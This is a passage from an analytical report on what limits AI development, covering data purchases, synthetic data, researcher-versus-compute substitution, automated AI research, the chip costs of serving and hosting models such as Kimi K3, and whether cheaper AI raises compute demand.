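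This data also loses its value quickly. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70%. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems for Surge, told Fast Company that he devises problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Developers therefore have to keep buying new tasks, and last year's collection gives them little protection against competitors.

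Competitors can also often buy the same tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure includes other kinds of data, and nobody has published a separate one for environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. An American laboratory can keep competitors from buying the same tasks by paying four to five times as much for exclusive rights, but the supplier can still use what it learned to build something similar for another customer.

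Expert tasks therefore favour developers with money, but they are much harder to restrict than chips. Dozens of companies sell them, and selling another copy costs the supplier almost nothing. Smaller developers can also use Prime Intellect's open collection of environments.

### Turning compute into data

A developer can also have its own models write training material. The supply is ample. By early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, but it is hard to know which of those words are worth training on. Models trained repeatedly on unfiltered model output tend to lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces this loss.

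Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. In programming, a developer can run a model's solutions and keep only those that pass the tests. It is much harder to check automatically whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound.

Filtering raises the compute needed to produce this data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a developer that keeps one token in ten uses 20 operations per parameter for each token it keeps. Training on that token takes the usual six more, which brings the total to more than four times the compute needed to train on existing text. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating and training on a trillion such tokens would take 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four-fifths of V3's pre-training compute.

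Synthetic data therefore favours developers with many chips and a strong model to write the answers. A developer with few chips can partly make up for this by training on a competitor's outputs, if it can get them. Better models may also reduce the value of expert data. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer could eventually have GPT-6 Astra write examples, or even build environments, instead of buying them.

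### Do more users make a better model?

According to the data flywheel argument, the developer of a popular model collects more user data, which it can use to improve the model and attract still more users. If this effect were strong, a newcomer couldn't catch up even with the same chips and researchers.

The leading company also has many users. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But people choose ChatGPT partly because its models are good, so its popularity doesn't show that user data made them better.

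Late entrants are a better test of whether a lab needs data from a large user base. Most people had never heard of DeepSeek before R1 matched o1 in mathematics in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions whose answers a program could check, so it didn't need users to tell it which answers were right. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and had far fewer users. Yet by early 2025 it apparently had a model that was smaller than GPT-4.5 and better at coding.

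DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly from what OpenAI learned from its users, because V3's training data included answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic was also collecting data from its own customers by 2025. Even so, both cases are evidence against a data flywheel strong enough to keep newcomers out.

User data may matter more for models that carry out long tasks. A chat log often doesn't show whether an answer helped, because satisfied and frustrated users may both leave without comment. A programming tool can record whether someone kept the model's changes and whether the code later worked. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes such a tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. The prices in China suggest that developers find such records useful, but also that a company without users can buy some.

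### What a rival can't buy

A developer with enough money and chips can get most of the data it needs for a general-purpose model. It can collect public text, pay experts to write tasks, and generate synthetic data with its own models. A Chinese company that can't get enough chips can still buy tasks from American suppliers, but it can't train on as many of them or generate as much synthetic data.

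Data is a more independent source of power where a few owners control records that others cannot easily recreate. A hospital group might refuse to share its patient records, or a software company might keep competitors' agents out of its product. Such control could determine who builds the best model for a particular profession, but there is little evidence so far that it determines who leads in general capability.

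Data can be the binding constraint for a laboratory with idle chips and too few good training tasks. But a shortage of tasks doesn't give any one supplier the control over AI that a shortage of advanced chips gives the few companies that can make them.

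## Researchers, tacit knowledge and the experiments they need

A developer with money can usually buy chips and training tasks, but it can't always hire people who know how to use them. If those people are the scarce input, a developer's staff matters more than its chips. Whether this is true depends on how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and on how long AI research will need people.

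### What researchers said they lacked

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked American AI researchers what held back their work. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analysed 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones in *Resource Democratization*. 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data.

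Ratings like these don't identify the binding constraint, because every project needs skill whether or not skill is scarce. The survey's question about how respondents would spend a doubled budget is better evidence. In response, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy more or better compute. Respondents also abandoned projects for lack of data or staff more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because they had too little compute.

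The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, and about two-thirds of those who answered in full were academics. Most respondents resembled Laboratory B in the earlier example, which had more chips than ideas for using them. But the researchers who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough, and CSET adds that they more often made it their top budget priority. Of the researchers surveyed, they are the most similar to frontier developers, and they look more like Laboratory A.

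### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. In a large training run, it includes knowing when a jump in the loss is harmless, when to go back to an earlier copy of the model, and which results from small experiments will hold up at full size. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Another team would find it hard to learn from the paper what to do at each interruption.

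DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's chips, so it knew how to run a large training job. A few months later, in 2025, it tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed. Some of its knowledge apparently didn't carry over to different hardware, though Huawei's chips may simply have been unreliable.

DeepSeek is also the best evidence that this knowledge isn't confined to a few American companies. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Employees who change jobs carry methods between companies, but DeepSeek evidently trained much of its staff itself. It released R1 only four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a lack of tacit knowledge may well have delayed it, but not by years.

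### What Meta's money bought

Meta had plenty of chips and money when its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, so it is a good test of what people add. In June 2025 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, moved its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, a move Fortune (2025) described as a bet on capital, talent and computing power together. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the investment as a way to hire Wang and his best people, and reports that Meta offered other researchers several hundred million dollars each, and sometimes more than $1 billion.

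At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $200 million would rent about 11,000 chips for a year. Meta apparently thought some individuals were worth more than that. But such offers make sense only for a company that already has a great deal of compute. If Meta spends $100 billion on infrastructure, a researcher who makes that infrastructure 1% more productive is worth $1 billion, and the same researcher would be worth far less to a company with a few hundred chips. High pay could therefore mean that people matter more than compute, but it could equally mean that each makes the other more valuable.

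The new unit's first model was Muse Spark, which trailed GPT-5.5 by three ECI points in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta acknowledged that the model still lagged in programming and long autonomous tasks. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model yet, but described early research difficulties and internal politics.

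Muse Wonder followed in October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index, and Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives these scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
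| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

Meta had therefore come close to the leader on this index about 16 months after the reorganisation. It had also made progress on small models. Meta claims in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. But Griffin (2026) warns in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* that developers can game benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic also released newer models in November, so Meta's position may already have slipped.

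It is hard to say how much of this the new staff achieved, because Meta was also adding chips quickly. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. In the Cheeky Pint interview *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or more, before he had seen the new team's models. *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026 to offset its infrastructure spending. So Meta was paying a few researchers enormous sums while cutting thousands of other jobs partly to pay for chips.

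Llama 4 shows that a lot of compute isn't enough without the right people and organisation. We can't tell from the recovery whether the right people could have managed without more compute, because we haven't seen what Wang's team could do with a tenth of Meta's chips.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists would ask how easily a laboratory can substitute one input for the other. They often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

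F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

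When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and adding researchers can raise output without limit even if the number of chips stays the same. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips caps output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Laboratories A and B were an extreme case, with σ = 0, because each could complete only as many tests as its scarcer input allowed.

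The table gives research output for a laboratory that starts with an output of 1, with γ = 0.5:

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the researchers | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| A hundred times the researchers | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| A tenth of the chips | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| A tenth of the chips, ten times the researchers | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Suppose a laboratory loses nine-tenths of its chips and hires ten times as many researchers to compensate. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 0.5, the hiring raises output only from 18% to 20% of its original level. If σ is 2.5, the laboratory ends up with more than three times its original output. A government that restricts chips is therefore relying on σ being low.

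In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts, job postings and salary websites, and compute prices from chip rental prices. They then tested how compute per researcher changed as wages rose relative to compute prices.

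Their baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. In that version, the compute input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace frontier experiments at all.

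The same history can produce both answers. Suppose, for example, that wages stay constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a laboratory's main training run and its research compute per researcher both grow 100-fold. Researchers have become ten times more expensive relative to compute, and the laboratory uses 100 times as much compute per researcher, so σ = ln(100)/ln(10) = 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now takes 100 times as many operations, each at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which gives σ = 0.

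Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later spending comparison suggests research may take a much larger share. The assumption weakens the frontier-experiments version most, because it fixes the number of experiments at the same value for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they therefore can't learn much about how laboratories adjust that number.

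The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. σ falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices, which would make the two inputs complements rather than substitutes. The study also treats all researchers as interchangeable, but Meta's pay offers suggest they are not.

### How much compute past inventions took

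The two versions disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) addressed this question by studying 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used in every experiment in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

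Many of the experiments were tiny by current standards. Those in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight of DeepSeek's chips could perform in about four hours at the speed they reached while training V3. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. Most of these nine give mathematically identical results with less time or memory, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check them. Such innovations could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, took almost no FLOP but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

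Barnett also finds that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap on hardware equivalent to eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls probably won't slow it in rival countries.

The true effect of a cap could be smaller than half, because researchers would economise on compute, perhaps by stopping unpromising experiments earlier. It could also be larger, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and many of Barnett's sources didn't test their ideas at large scale. The Transformer shows why large tests matter. It took little compute to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of its advantage appears only in large training runs. A laboratory limited to eight chips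 could have invented it without finding out how valuable it was, and couldn't have made much use of it.

Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett's data come from open models and pre-training, so they miss whatever closed labs discovered and almost everything about reinforcement learning.

Research is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chip prices fell. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold in the American rule on rented chips. So a limit that would not have affected most past research could begin to hold back new research within a few years.

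### When chips do the research

So far, people have supplied the labour in these calculations. A laboratory can also run AI models as researchers, and Whitfill and Wu write its total research labour as

L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough chips to run 1,000 equally good AI researchers. If better algorithms triple A, the same chips run 3,000 AI researchers and total labour doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. Tripling the chips would have the same effect.

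A shortage of chips does more damage to a laboratory if AI models do nearly all its research. A laboratory with human researchers that loses nine-tenths of its chips still has its researchers, and its output in the CES table falls to between 0.18 and 0.46 of its previous level. If AI models do the research, the laboratory loses nine-tenths of its researchers as well as nine-tenths of its experiments. Its output then falls to 0.1 whatever the value of σ, because both inputs shrink together. A developer could no longer use talent to make up for missing chips, except where it had better models than its rivals.

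The most detailed published figure on how far AI has automated AI research comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and it hasn't published the categories or their individual ratings.

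A 26% share also doesn't mean the work went 26% faster. People still supervised the work Claude led. Even if that work had taken no human time, the same staff would have had only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as long for everything else. Claude presumably helps with the rest too, but the figure doesn't measure that help.

Public measures of capability don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress either. Twice the frontier's average pace would be 28 ECI points a year, but the highest score rose by only about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 20 by Globaia's figure. This is only weak evidence about research done in the summer of 2026, because most of it had little time to affect models released by September. Progress can also stay steady while research effort grows if new ideas are getting harder to find.

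Tadepalli asks whether such automation could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, a process he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. In his model, this requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It has to be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will limit the pace of research. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or the laboratory will just spread the same chips over more tasks.

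Tadepalli calculates separate returns on efficiency and capability, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. The return on efficiency is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is ln(2.5)/ln(2.4), or about 1.07 with his unrounded figures. He derives a return on capability of 3.45 from the growth of METR's time horizon, estimating that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

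Both returns pass the test, but the return for efficiency barely passes, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, which is also the input researchers disagree about most. The earlier rough correction of 1.12-fold a year, which applies to training models and not to running them, would give a return of only 0.13.

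The model also assumes that researchers can always run the experiments they need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute, training compute, inference compute and human labour as possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the first two. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments version is right, a laboratory could have millions of AI researchers and still progress slowly because they were waiting for chips to test their ideas.

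The argument that people are the binding input is therefore likely to weaken as AI takes over more research, whether or not progress accelerates. This may not be obvious at first, because pay offers like Meta's could keep rising even as chips supply most of the research labour. While AI still can't do some essential tasks, the few people who can do them become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper.

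## Running models at scale as a source of power

Even a cheaply trained model can need many chips to have much effect on the world. The number depends on how many copies run at once, how fast they run and how much reasoning they generate before answering.

### What a training budget could generate

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while generating a token takes only about 2N. The training budget would therefore pay for

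6ND / 2N = 3D

generated tokens. N cancels out, so this holds for a model of any size. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters active for each token. The table applies the rule to DeepSeek-V3, to Zhipu's GLM-5, using figures from freeCodeCamp, and to DeepSeek's 2026 flagship, using figures from Jiemian's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens the same compute could generate |
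|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 44 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 86 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 99 trillion |

A popular service could generate 44 trillion tokens within weeks. The R1 answers that DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models averaged 5,355 tokens. If each of the 380 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot received one answer of that length a day, the service would generate 2 trillion tokens a day. After about 22 days, it would have used more compute than V3's training did.

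The real figure is lower than 44 trillion, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. To write one token, V3 has to read its 37 billion active parameters from memory, which is 37 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Hardware that reads 4 terabytes a second could do this 108 times a second, performing about 8 × 10¹² operations a second, or 2% of the speed that each of DeepSeek's chips reached in training. Companies avoid much of this waste by answering many users at once, so that the chips read the parameters once for the whole group.

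Long conversations limit the size of the group, because the numbers stored for earlier tokens also take up memory. Even with V3's compressed attention, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A hundred such conversations take about as much memory as V3's weights. The 2N rule leaves out the attention calculation, which grows with the length of the text, and the computation needed to read the user's prompt.

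Suppose all this cuts the speed to a fifth of what DeepSeek's chips reached in training. The chip-hours used to train V3 would then generate about 9 trillion tokens. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could still run about 29,000 copies at once, each generating 65 tokens a second. A developer that can train a model can therefore run many copies of it as soon as training ends, though it can't use the same chips to train the next model at the same time.

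### Paying for more thought

Reasoning models score higher when they work longer. Lin and Heim described this in The Wire China in early 2025 as a new scaling law. A model can also use extra compute to try a problem several times.

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with one answer per question, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers. Voting removed about 40% of the errors and, if it used 16 answers, took 16 times as much compute.

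Extra attempts help more when a program can check whether an answer is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 99% for 44. Extra attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all.

A single run of a leading model is cheap. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most advanced model in August 2026, wrote 65 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting and took 97 seconds to start its answer. If it was writing out its reasoning throughout those 97 seconds, it used about 6,300 tokens, which would cost 19 cents at OpenAI's price of $30 per million. It took an average of 7.7 minutes on six realistic work tasks. At 65 tokens a second, that is at most 30,000 tokens, or 90 cents, plus the cost of reading the task. Making 44 attempts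 at one such task would cost about $40.

Customers can also use compute to save time. OpenAI offered selected customers an "Ultrafast" version of the same model that generates up to 750 tokens a second. It finished the six tasks in 83 seconds each, according to the chipmaker Cerebras, which has an interest in the result. The tasks sped up less than text generation did, presumably because some of the time is spent on other things. The six minutes saved might not matter to a programmer, but they probably would to someone defending a network during an attack.

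### How many workers the chips can replace

If models can do whole jobs, the number of models a company can run roughly measures how much work it can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of Anthropic's future scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000.

Such a company would have few employees but a very large compute bill. Suppose it replaces each of the other 99,900 people with an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that writes 65 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Moonshot's Kimi K3, each agent would cost about $7,000 a year and all of them about $700 million. Running them day and night would cost about $3 billion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million, would cost more than three times as much. These figures exclude the tokens the agents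 read, which could far outnumber the tokens they write.

The agents might still be much cheaper than the employees, so the scenario isn't absurd. But a small company could run the agents only if it had hundreds of millions of dollars and a supplier with enough chips. The supplier could raise its prices or serve someone else first.

However, the number of agents is a crude measure. One Ultrafast agent writes as much as eleven ordinary ones. A thousand agents on the same problem may mostly repeat each other's mistakes, and someone has to check what they produce. The count is most useful when the work can be split into many separate tasks, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws.

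### When developers couldn't serve their customers

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought K3 had cut China's lag to a matter of weeks. He also expected Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve millions of users a month. If he is right, a shortage of chips limited how many people Moonshot could serve much more than how good a model it could build.

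The evidence about DeepSeek is less clear. The company released V4 in April 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release* reports a milder notice, in which DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited V4-Pro's capacity and that prices should fall once Huawei's new systems arrived in the second half of the year.

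The launch prices look like rationing. According to Baptista, DeepSeek said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because of this shortage. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. V4-Pro therefore needs only 3.8 times as many operations per token and only 5.6 times as many parameters held in memory.

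But in May DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, which is odd if chips are scarce. Digital Pakistan, relaying a Reuters report, says DeepSeek didn't confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips explained the cut. In August DeepSeek raised the price from $0.87 to $3.96 per million output tokens at busy hours, and to half that at other times. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026) says the new prices should encourage customers to move work to less busy hours. The increase is consistent with a shortage at busy hours, but DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares and may just have wanted more revenue.

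Chips were also scarce outside China. The Economist, as reprinted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, reported in April 2026 that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 had risen by about 30% since November because customers couldn't get newer chips. Amazon had nearly sold out of access to one of its own AI chips. But American companies could bid for the best hardware, while export controls kept much of it from their Chinese competitors.

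### Hosting a model that anyone can download

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so other companies can serve the customers it had to turn away, but they need a lot of hardware to do so. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, because only 16 of its 896 experts are active at a time. Any expert might be needed for the next token, so the host has to keep all of them in fast memory. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, measured the weights at 1,561 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of the H100 version it used. Conversations take up additional memory.

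Estimates of the hardware differ because some describe the least that will work and others describe a fast service for many users:

| Setup for Kimi K3 | Chips | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the guide to vLLM, a free program for serving models | 8 Nvidia GB300s | Not given |
| Estimate for a practical speed | 12–16 Nvidia H200s | 100–200 million yen to buy |
| Hyperstack's setup with older chips | 32 Nvidia H100s | $64 an hour to rent |
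| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 or more | About 17 million yuan to buy |

vLLM's guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several groups of chips for production traffic. Raymond (2026) gives the yen estimate in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？* and considers K3 out of reach for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes. Hyperstack relays Moonshot's recommendation. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the recommended setup would cost 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) and use 45 kilowatts of power, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

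A host also needs software that can handle K3's unusual design, which breaks assumptions built into ordinary programs for serving models, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains. But the developers of two serving programs had compatible versions ready when the weights came out, so a small company doesn't have to solve these problems itself.

Most customers would still do better to pay for access than to run K3 themselves. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips costs $1,536 a day, which would buy about 100 million output tokens from Moonshot. A company would need about 18 agents, each writing 65 tokens a second around the clock, to use that many in a day. Below that level, hosting K3 makes sense mainly for a company that wants to keep its data private or fears losing access.

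People can use smaller hardware if they accept a worse model. GLM-5 takes about 1,490 gigabytes at its original 16 bits per weight. A version with most weights compressed to about 2 bits each takes 241 gigabytes and fits on a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory, but freeCodeCamp warns that it won't match the full model's test scores. An individual can therefore run some version of a strong open-weight model, but not thousands of copies of the best one.

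### Which kinds of power need many chips

Copies of a model can run in different data centres and on older hardware. Hyperstack served K3 on H100s, which came out in 2022 and aren't on the official list of supported chips. A government that watches only the largest data centres would miss most installations the size of Hyperstack's.

Chinese chips are also closer to adequate for running models than for training them. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, while the South China Morning Post reports that leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. If Huawei can make enough chips, it could therefore relieve a shortage of inference compute sooner than one of training compute.

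Older chips are still a poor substitute for newer ones at scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips generate 30 times as many tokens a second on frontier workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier. Part of that gain comes from a year of software improvements. But a company limited to old chips would still need many more of them, along with the space and electricity to run them.

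The cost of running a given model also falls quickly, which helps a company that needs a fixed number of answers. But a developer with ten times as many chips as a competitor can still run ten times as many copies of an equally efficient model, however cheap each copy becomes.

Some harms require only one running copy of a model. If K3 could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a criminal group could rent Hyperstack's setup for a month for about $46,000. A group that isn't in a hurry could make its attempts one after another, since 44 attempts at a problem, at 7.7 minutes each, take less than six hours. Inference compute is therefore a weak check on a dangerous capability once someone has published the weights, and controls on who can obtain the model or the necessary materials matter more.

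Inference compute is a much tighter constraint when the aim is to serve millions of people, replace a large workforce or find security flaws faster than an opponent. It also limits a developer that uses models to write training data or do research. Even then, an open-weight developer's shortage restricts its own service more than the use of its model. Moonshot couldn't take new subscribers, but a cloud company with spare chips could offer them K3. Large commercial hosts have to accept extra terms under Moonshot's licence, so Moonshot may still earn something from them, but the cloud company would decide whom to serve first.

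## Whether cheaper AI raises total demand for compute

If each answer from a model takes fewer operations, the world might need fewer chips, or people might ask for so many more answers that it needs more. Investors feared that demand for chips would fall in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, whose base model had reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. Developers who could train good models so cheaply seemed likely to buy less hardware, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply in what Mint later called a "$1 trillion market panic".

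Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was among those who replied by citing the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made it worth burning for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the belief that using fuel economically reduces consumption: "the very contrary is the truth". Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the original saving.

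### When efficiency raises total use

Suppose people buy S tasks from AI models at a price of p per task, and

S = A × p^(−ε)

A sets the overall level of demand. ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a better method cuts the compute per task by a factor of k, and sellers cut the price by the same factor, people buy k^ε times as many tasks. Each task takes 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

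k^ε / k = k^(ε−1)

Total compute therefore rises only if ε is above 1. For a tenfold efficiency gain (k = 10), the formula gives:

| Elasticity (ε) | Tasks people buy | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times as many | A quarter |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Half |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Double |

The 1865 coal example is a poor guide to which row applies to AI. *Carbon Connect* (2024) cites research in which the rebound cancelled only 10–40% of the energy saved. For a small efficiency gain, that means an ε of 0.1 to 0.4.

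The formula also assumes that compute is the whole cost of a task. Suppose a task costs $5 in compute and $5 for a person to check the result. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts the total only from $10 to $5.50. Even with an ε of 1.3, people then buy about 2.2 times as many tasks, each using a tenth of the compute, so total compute falls to 22% of its old level. Cheaper models may do little to raise demand for compute until people can also spend less time checking the results.

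Unlike better algorithms, cheaper chips lower the price of each operation without changing how many operations a task takes. If the price falls by a factor of k and the price elasticity of demand is ε, total operations grow by a factor of k^ε, so they increase whenever ε is above zero. A rise in the world's total computing is therefore not enough to establish the Jevons paradox.

### Epoch AI's case for more spending

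Epoch AI gave the fullest reply to the investors in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025). Its argument depends on how easily AI can replace other things that people pay for. If AI replaces them easily, a fall in its price will raise the share of the economy's spending that goes to AI. The argument doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox, which economists widely dispute for modern energy markets. Epoch AI notes that more efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money.

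Epoch AI's main evidence is that developers' spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since spending might have risen even faster without the efficiency gains.

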